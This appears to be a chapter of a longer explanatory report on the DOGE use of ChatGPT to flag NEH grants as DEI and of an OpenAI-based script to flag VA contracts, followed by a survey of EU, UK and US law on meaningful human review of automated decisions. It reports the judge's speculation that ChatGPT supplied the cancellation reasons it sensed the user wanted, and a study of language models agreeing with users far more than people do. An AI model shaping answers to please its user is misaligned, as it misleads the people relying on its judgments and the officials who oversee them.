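The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. Expert panels, agency staff and an advisory council normally review proposals before the chair decides. One senior official could remember only a couple of cancelled grants in about two decades, and in his examples the recipients had broken the grant terms. In April 2025, DOGE staff cancelled more than 1,400 grants in three days. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in New York later reconstructed how the staff chose those grants, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

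New executive orders had required agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". The agency's own staff did the first review, rating each grant awarded since January 2021 "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable" for its connection with those subjects.

On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and before joining the administration neither had worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, the agency sent them the staff ratings.

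Fox then used ChatGPT to look for a DEI connection in grants that staff had rated "not applicable". For each grant, he entered the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes." or "No." and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), which sued over the cancellations, show that the prompt also included an instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

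The prompt didn't define DEI, and Fox testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The words "at all" made the question so broad that almost any project about people could qualify. ChatGPT had to choose yes or no, with no option to refer a doubtful case to a person. It also had to answer before it explained, so the explanation couldn't influence the answer.

Like ChatGPT, Fox and Cavanaugh worked only from the short descriptions and didn't open the applications, the assessments by agency staff or the projects' websites. When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether the description was exhaustive, he called it "thorough".

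### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reported that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 descriptions, or 91%. The court papers only partly support this. ACLS counts 1,162 descriptions, which matches the spreadsheet cells McMahon cites. McMahon also gives 1,057, but as the number of grants the government marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason. She cites the list of cancelled grants, and Fox built his final lists from both ChatGPT's answers and the staff ratings. The 91% may therefore not be the rate at which ChatGPT answered "yes".

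The individual answers are easier to assess:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| New heating and air conditioning for a history museum | Better preservation gives "greater access to diverse audiences" |
| Repairs to Albany's oldest surviving Dutch colonial building | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a whale skeleton | It creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
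| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |

The last project is clearly connected with race, but the others show how broadly the question could be interpreted. McMahon speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. However, the words "at all" may be enough to explain many of the answers.

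The answers were also inconsistent. Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating and air conditioning in the spreadsheet, and ChatGPT had flagged two of them. McMahon compared two projects for or about veterans. ChatGPT linked one to DEI because the project recognised Chinese American veterans. It answered "No" for the other, a reading programme in West Texas, because that project "focuses on veterans".

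### What became of the staff ratings

According to ACLS, if staff had flagged a grant as a DEI risk, Fox marked it as involving DEI, which removed any distinctions staff had drawn among the flagged grants. If staff had rated a grant "not applicable", Fox asked ChatGPT for a second opinion, so the expert's rating wasn't enough to protect the grant.

DOGE also cancelled most of the grants for which ChatGPT answered "No". The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, roughly 400 more than the number marked as DEI, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled the grants not marked as DEI because the previous administration had awarded them.

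Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the spreadsheet before the cancellations, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April, he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component. He also described many of the projects as "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", Rogelberg reports. But he conceded in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

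Lawyers later questioned McDonald under oath about some of ChatGPT's answers. One concerned a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps that readers can lift. ChatGPT had linked the plan to DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said the answer "mischaracterizes the grant".

### The ruling and the government's defence

ACLS, two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant recipients sued in May 2025. A year later, McMahon ruled in their favour on three grounds:

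- **Free speech.** The government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked or with the previous administration.
- **Equal protection.** The government had violated the Fifth Amendment by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose grants. Fox testified that the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."
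- **Legal authority.** Congress had given funding decisions to the agency's chair, and DOGE had no power to make them.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. She didn't order it to pay the money immediately, because claims for payment may belong in a different court.

The government had argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to follow the president's priorities and reduce waste, that it didn't have to fund every kind of speech, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. It also suggested that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

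McMahon replied that the answers were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had carried out "any meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense". Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

McMahon made this finding to show that the government was responsible for ChatGPT's answers. She wasn't setting a general test of how much human review the law requires, a question the next section covers. In her view, the cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox had reviewed the answers and corrected every mistaken DEI label, because the government couldn't cancel grants for being related to DEI and DOGE couldn't cancel grants at all.

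The scholarly associations have their own appeal, separate from any challenge to the 2026 ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that ACLS appealed in August 2025 against an earlier order that dismissed part of the case. The dismissed claims concerned programme closures and staff cuts at the agency, not ChatGPT.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

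The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and outside companies supply it with everything from nursing tools to internet access. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote a script to find contracts the department could cancel, which he called "MUNCHABLE". The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia finished a first version of the script on his second day. The investigative news organisation ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing. ProPublica also published parts of the script's prompt with the experts' comments in a companion article.

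The script first prompted an OpenAI model to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to classify the contract as munchable or not. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, which usually cover the first few pages. The experts pointed out that OpenAI has models that accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the department had already signed a contract for it.

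GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how the prompt sorted contracts into levels. It instructed the model to keep contracts for direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and for consultants whose work the department couldn't do itself. The model was also told to mark for cutting DEI programmes, as well as services "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care.

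Much of this depended on terms that the prompt didn't define, including "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" and DEI. The prompt included an instruction to consider whether prices were reasonable, but no information about normal prices. It also listed work that VA staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. Lavingia acknowledged that some of these jobs might be better left to contractors, and that a hiring freeze prevented the department from recruiting people to do them.

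The model flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that it was several layers removed from patient care and the department could probably provide it itself. It also flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. For the lift contract, it returned "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract. It then treated the contract as administrative support and marked it "munchable", although the contract described the lifts as critical safety devices.

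The extracted values were wrong too. The model reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the script had read an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in public databases such as USASpending. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

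ProPublica found that every clarification added to the prompt based on past errors concerned contracts that the model had failed to flag. Lavingia recalled that one set of clarifications probably followed a complaint from someone at DOGE that an earlier version wasn't "being aggressive enough". A fair comparison of prompt versions would also have counted contracts that the model flagged wrongly, as an earlier section explained.

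### Who was supposed to check the list

Lavingia admitted that his code made mistakes, and said he knew other people would vet the list before anyone made a final decision. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He gave VA employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and said no contract ended "without human review".

The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as "commonsense" and said that decisions to cancel or shrink contracts followed several reviews by VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. He added that the department wouldn't cancel services for veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

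If those reviews were thorough, a crude first list may have done little damage. But many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who had made the final decisions. When DOGE picked out contracts earlier in the year, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend them, and one email limited each defence to 255 characters. Those incidents happened before Lavingia wrote his tool, so they aren't evidence of how staff reviewed his list.

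The number of cancellations doesn't settle the question either. Lavingia's tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, the department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica had identified at least two dozen of these on the DOGE list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The small overlap might mean reviewers rejected most of the tool's suggestions, or only that ProPublica couldn't trace more of the cancellations. The department might also have cancelled some of those contracts without the tool.

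### How the records became public

People affected by the NEH cancellations couldn't see how DOGE had chosen which grants to cut. One version of the letter to grant recipients mentioned the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but not DEI or ChatGPT. A museum director who received it would have had no reason to argue that an air conditioning grant was unrelated to DEI.

The government initially gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. After McMahon ordered it to supply the missing material, it produced about 3,700 more, including the first evidence of how Fox had used ChatGPT. Signal had automatically deleted some messages between officials, but McMahon said the record was "damning enough" without them.

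In the VA case, a source gave reporters internal documents and later a memory card containing the code, according to GIJN. Lavingia had also published a version of the script online, with permission from Elon Musk, who led DOGE at the time. Reporters could then compare the prompt with its results and ask experts what had gone wrong.

In both cases, readable records made it much easier for outsiders to find faults. But the outsiders read the records after the agencies had started cancelling grants and contracts. They also picked striking examples, so their findings can't show what share of all the answers was wrong.

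### What an expert could have seen beforehand

Someone who knew the agency's work could have found most of the faults without any knowledge of programming:

| Fault | Where it was visible | Could a domain expert have caught it first? |
|---|---|---|
| **NEH:** DEI had no definition | The prompt | Yes, by reading one sentence |
| **NEH:** ChatGPT saw only a short description | The prompt with a description filled in | Yes, if she knew what a full application contains |
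| **NEH:** Some reasons made no sense | The spreadsheet | Yes, by comparing the reason with the project |
| **NEH:** Similar projects got different answers | Several rows side by side | Probably, by searching for similar projects |
| **NEH:** The reasons for cancelling were unlawful | The question itself, read alongside the law | Perhaps, with a lawyer's help |
| **VA:** The model saw only 10,000 characters | The code, or a full trace | Yes, if she could see where the text stopped |
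| **VA:** Key terms were unclear | The prompt | Yes |
| **VA:** About 1,100 contracts had the same false value | The list of values | Yes, by sorting it |
| **VA:** The model flagged the ceiling lifts | The output and the contract | Yes, by reading both |
| **VA:** Clarifications addressed only missed contracts | Successive prompt versions and the reasons for each change | Yes, if someone had recorded the reasons |

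A good inspection tool would have helped with some of these faults. With a full trace, a contracting officer could have seen that the model never received the later pages of a contract, which the prompt alone wouldn't have shown. Saved prompt versions, with the reason for each change, would have made the one-sided revisions easier to notice.

Sorting or searching a spreadsheet was the quickest way to find both the false contract values and the inconsistent NEH answers. Opening one case at a time would have been a poor way to find the false values, because a single $34 million contract might look plausible at a department as large as the VA. The error becomes obvious when the same value appears on 1,100 contracts.

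Brandon Roberts, a ProPublica reporter, told GIJN that people don't need experience with AI to think about what happens if a tool flags something incorrectly. A nurse could have tested the VA prompt on a few contracts she considered essential, such as the one for ceiling lifts. An NEH programme officer could have tested the grant prompt on ten projects she knew had nothing to do with DEI. If ChatGPT had answered "Yes" for most of them, she would have known the question was too broad before anyone ran it on more than a thousand grants.

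Lack of time is only a partial excuse. At two minutes each, one person could have read all 1,162 NEH descriptions and answers in about 39 hours, and most of the cancellations came three weeks after DOGE's first meeting with the agency. The VA's job was harder, since spending 20 minutes on each of its 76,000 contracts would take more than 25,000 hours, but reviewing only 2,000 flagged contracts at that rate would take about 670. Ten people could do that in less than two weeks, and one of them could check the prompt for undefined terms in a few minutes.

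The larger obstacle at the NEH was that Fox and Cavanaugh could ignore the agency's objections. Staff had already rated grants "not applicable", and Fox treated those ratings as a reason to look again. McDonald, the acting chair, held the office to which Congress had given funding decisions. He was also the agency's general counsel, so he had legal training. He saw the spreadsheet before the cancellations and objected to some of them. A trace would have strengthened his objection by showing him the undefined term and the words "at all", but Fox and Cavanaugh could still have ignored it.

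## What does the law count as real human review?

In the NEH case, Judge McMahon found no meaningful review of ChatGPT's reasons, but she didn't need to decide how much review would have been enough. Legislators and regulators in Europe and the United States have tried to define that. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under privacy law in the EU, the UK and California, special rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision.

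### Duties under the AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance, which probably covers the grant office. Adding a caseworker wouldn't change that, because according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement matters to the classification only as evidence that a system does something minor, such as preparing a file. The Commission would also assess linked components together, so the office couldn't avoid the rules by having one model collect the documents and another decide. The guidelines won't be binding even when final.

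The office may also be a provider. The European Commission interprets the law to mean that an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Writing a prompt that has a general-purpose model assess hardship claims could well count as such a change.

Article 14 requires that overseers can understand, override and stop a high-risk system. The provider must make this possible by building in safeguards, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. But the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as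 picking a face out of a crowd, so a refused hardship grant doesn't need a second check. The law can waive the two-person rule for police and border control.

The wording on automation bias is even weaker, because it requires only awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that it falls on providers although much of the bias comes from the system's design and the setting where people use it. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors, so awareness alone probably won't protect many applicants.

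The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the separate duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. They must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case, which the NEH did not tell its museums. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or basic rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that in July 2026 the EU softened its general duty on staff training in AI but kept the stricter duty for high-risk systems.

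Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how a system worked and spot risks. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Datadog's annotated traces can expire after 90 days, so an office that let them expire would need to keep another copy.

A complete trace is a good start on complying with Article 12, but it's unclear how much of a trace the law requires. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, only remote biometric systems must record particular items, including the input behind a match and the names of the people who verified it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions fall short of what the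 Act requires. It proposes also recording when a person checked the system, when authority passed from one party to another, and who owned the final decision. That is a broad reading of the law, since legislators required the verifier's name only for biometric systems, but keeping these records is still good practice. In the cleaner's case, they would have shown that two caseworkers and a team leader judged the prompt and that nobody was responsible for reopening her refusal.

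None of these duties applies to the grant office yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A private employer's system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The office could therefore run its current system for more than three years before the Act required a competent person to oversee it.

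### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, protects people from certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, it applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person generally has safeguards, such as the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

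The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person in the process. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, and usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA for details of the score but got only a general account of the method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

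The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the court reasoned that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It also reasoned that if only the lender's step had counted, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score worked. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

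Suppose the grant office's caseworkers read 1,000 of the model's refusals before the letters go out, and uphold 990. The ruling doesn't settle whether the model has made those decisions, because it concerned a score that passed from one organisation to another. But its reasoning is still a problem for the office, since 990 in 1,000 is surely "almost all cases". The office could reply that the model is usually right, but the 99% rate can't show whether the caseworkers agreed after careful review or simply rubber-stamped the refusals. The planted errors described earlier would be far better evidence, because caseworkers who uphold nearly every real refusal but catch most of the planted ones are clearly making their own judgments.

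### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has written a more explicit test. A person counts as involved in a decision only if she:

1. knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
2. reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

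The rules apply to businesses that make significant decisions about loans, housing, jobs, health care and the like, not to a city office. From January 2027, a business that lets software make such a decision without human involvement must tell people beforehand, let them opt out (with some exceptions) and answer their questions about how it used the technology. It must also assess the risks. If its reviewers pass the three-part test, the technology does not count as automated decision-making and those duties do not apply.

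That gives the business a strong incentive to do the least review that passes. A lender with 40,000 applications a year would need 10,000 hours to spend 15 minutes on each, but only about 333 hours to spend 30 seconds. Critics warned of this during the consultation, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records their comments with the agency's replies. Some said companies had avoided New York City's law on hiring software by adding minimal human involvement. Others wanted the test to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time" and read the developer's description of how the technology reaches decisions.

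The agency rejected both additions. It replied that analysing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources", and that a business can't avoid the rules by claiming a review that doesn't meet the standard. Businesses, by contrast, had complained that a duty to consider "relevant" information could be endless. The agency told them that a reviewer needn't read everything.

The agency is right that someone who only clicks "approve" fails the second part of the test. But that failure could go undetected, because the business makes the first judgment about its own reviewers. If it decides that they pass, the applicant gets no notice under these rules and may never know there was a review to question. The AI Act avoids this problem because a human reviewer adds to a high-risk system's safeguards without removing the others.

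### Britain and Colorado

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge that, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

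The new law is more permissive than the GDPR. Organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell people, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health information, which many hardship applications contain. A British council therefore has less reason to claim falsely that a person made the decision, although real human involvement would still exempt it from the extra safeguards.

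Public bodies in the UK must also follow older principles developed by judges. A body with discretion must not restrict that discretion unlawfully. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of an official who could choose among several outcomes but sets up a process that allows only a yes or no to an algorithm's recommendation. Many review forms work this way. If a council can pay part of a grant, or pay it in instalments, a form whose only question is "Was the label right?" could lead it into an unlawful decision, even if a conscientious caseworker fills it in. Officials must also take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from or how good they were. A trace that shows every document the model received would help with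 that explanation.

Colorado's 2023 privacy rules let people opt out of profiling behind certain important decisions if software decides alone, or if a person reviews the result without giving it meaningful consideration. A company can refuse the opt-out only if someone meaningfully considered the data or the output and had authority to change the outcome. In 2024, Colorado passed a separate AI law that promised people an appeal against adverse high-stakes decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators couldn't agree on revisions in 2025 and postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. Because the AI law has been so unsettled, anyone relying on it should check the text now in force.

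### What an inspection tool can supply

| Legal requirement | What a tool can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and interpret its output (AI Act, California) | The prompt, the case material and the output in readable form | Knowledge of the grant rules and of the model's usual mistakes |
| Consider other relevant information (GDPR guidelines, California) | The documents the model received | Facts missing from the file, and time to look for them |
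| Change the decision (all of these laws) | A box for the corrected answer | Authority, and a connection to whatever sends the letters |
| Stop the system (AI Act) | A way to restore an earlier prompt version | A stop procedure, and permission to use it |
| Stay aware of automation bias (AI Act) | A screen that hides the label until the reviewer has chosen her own | A manager who accepts slower work |
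| Keep records (AI Act) | Traces, prompt versions and reviewers' labels | A storage period of at least six months |
| Competence, training and support (AI Act) | Results from planted errors | Suitable staff, and someone to teach them |

Tools help most with records and access. They can also help prove that someone looked at a decision, but that proof is easy to overrate. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) recounts a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A log might still have shown a person's name beside every label. Records can also count against the organisation. If the log shows that a caseworker upheld a refusal nine seconds after opening the file, the applicant's lawyer could use it to argue that the review wasn't genuine.

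Competence is harder to document. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies assume an organisational chart proves competent oversight. A chart only shows who manages whom, so a regulator would learn more from the share of planted errors each reviewer catches, the number of files she reviews in a day and a few decisions she reversed, with her reasons.

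How long a reviewer has for each case depends on staffing. If one caseworker had to read all of the grant office's roughly 160 applications each working day, she would have about two and a half minutes for each. That is too short to analyse a set of bank statements, even with excellent training and every document on her screen. Of these authorities, only California's regulator expressly tied the test to time, and it did so in a reply to comments rather than in the test itself.

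Even if software lets a caseworker edit a label, her manager can still reject the change. Formal power may not be enough either. At the NEH, McDonald conceded to DOGE a decision that Congress had given to his office. An organisation could test whether its reviewers have real influence by counting how often their objections changed the result and checking what happened to those who objected often.

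None of these laws expressly requires the reviewer to be independent of the people who wrote the prompt or who benefit from faster decisions. The two-person check for biometric systems comes closest, but both people can work for the same manager. A blind comparison can hide which prompt version produced an output, but it doesn't remove a caseworker's incentive to rush when their bonus depends on clearing the queue.

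### Whether review rules protect people

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, because they miss the algorithm's mistakes and override it when they shouldn't. As a result, he argues, promising oversight gives the public a false sense of security. It also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial system, since the reviewer will supposedly catch the errors. When she doesn't, the agency and the supplier can blame her, and nobody asks whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all.

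Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision in question and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and approve or reject it.

The trials described earlier support his first argument, though they also show that people's performance varies a good deal with the task and the kind of help they get. Practitioners commonly share his worry about false security. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

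Imperfect review still corrects some mistakes. If caseworkers find 20 of 50 wrongful refusals without overturning sound decisions, 20 people get money they would otherwise have lost. Review also gives an applicant someone who can hear her explanation and change the result, which matters to the cleaner whatever the average error rate. It also makes a named official accountable for the decision.

Part of this disagreement depends on what the office would do without a reviewer. If it would use the model anyway, those 20 corrections are a clear gain. But if the city council agrees to replace its caseworkers' own decisions because it was promised review, the 30 remaining wrongful refusals belong in the comparison too. The council should then ask how many wrongful refusals its caseworkers used to make, as Green's proposal would force it to do.

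Accountability is a weaker argument for human review than it seems, because an agency can be answerable without a reviewer. In McMahon, the court held the government responsible for ChatGPT's answers even though nobody had properly reviewed them. A reviewer may also take the blame for a prompt and workload that other people set.

The AI Act addresses part of Green's objection by imposing other duties for high-risk systems, which still apply when a human reviews the decisions. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require a trial showing that the planned oversight catches errors, as Green proposes. An office could run one voluntarily by putting planted errors through its review queue before any real applicant depends on it.

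In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks both the research and the AI Act focus too much on one person facing one machine. She argues that expertise develops through relationships, so good oversight depends on how professionals deal with one another, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. A caseworker who would once have asked a colleague about an odd file may instead accept the AI's fluent rationale. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. She worries that professionals who get used to such agreement will tolerate less criticism from colleagues.

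Her essay is theoretical, and she doesn't test whether offices with closer working relationships catch more errors. But her theory fits the cleaner's case, where the office learned something because a team leader read two caseworkers' conflicting notes. It conflicts somewhat with the advice that reviewers should judge separately, since people who talk first may only copy each other. Caseworkers can work closely and still judge separately if they record their own answers before they discuss the file.

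Banks also counts the people affected by decisions among those who shape good oversight. They are the easiest to leave out because they have no login to the inspection tool. A caseworker could have phoned the cleaner, asked how her employer paid her, and learned in a minute or two what the bank statements couldn't show.
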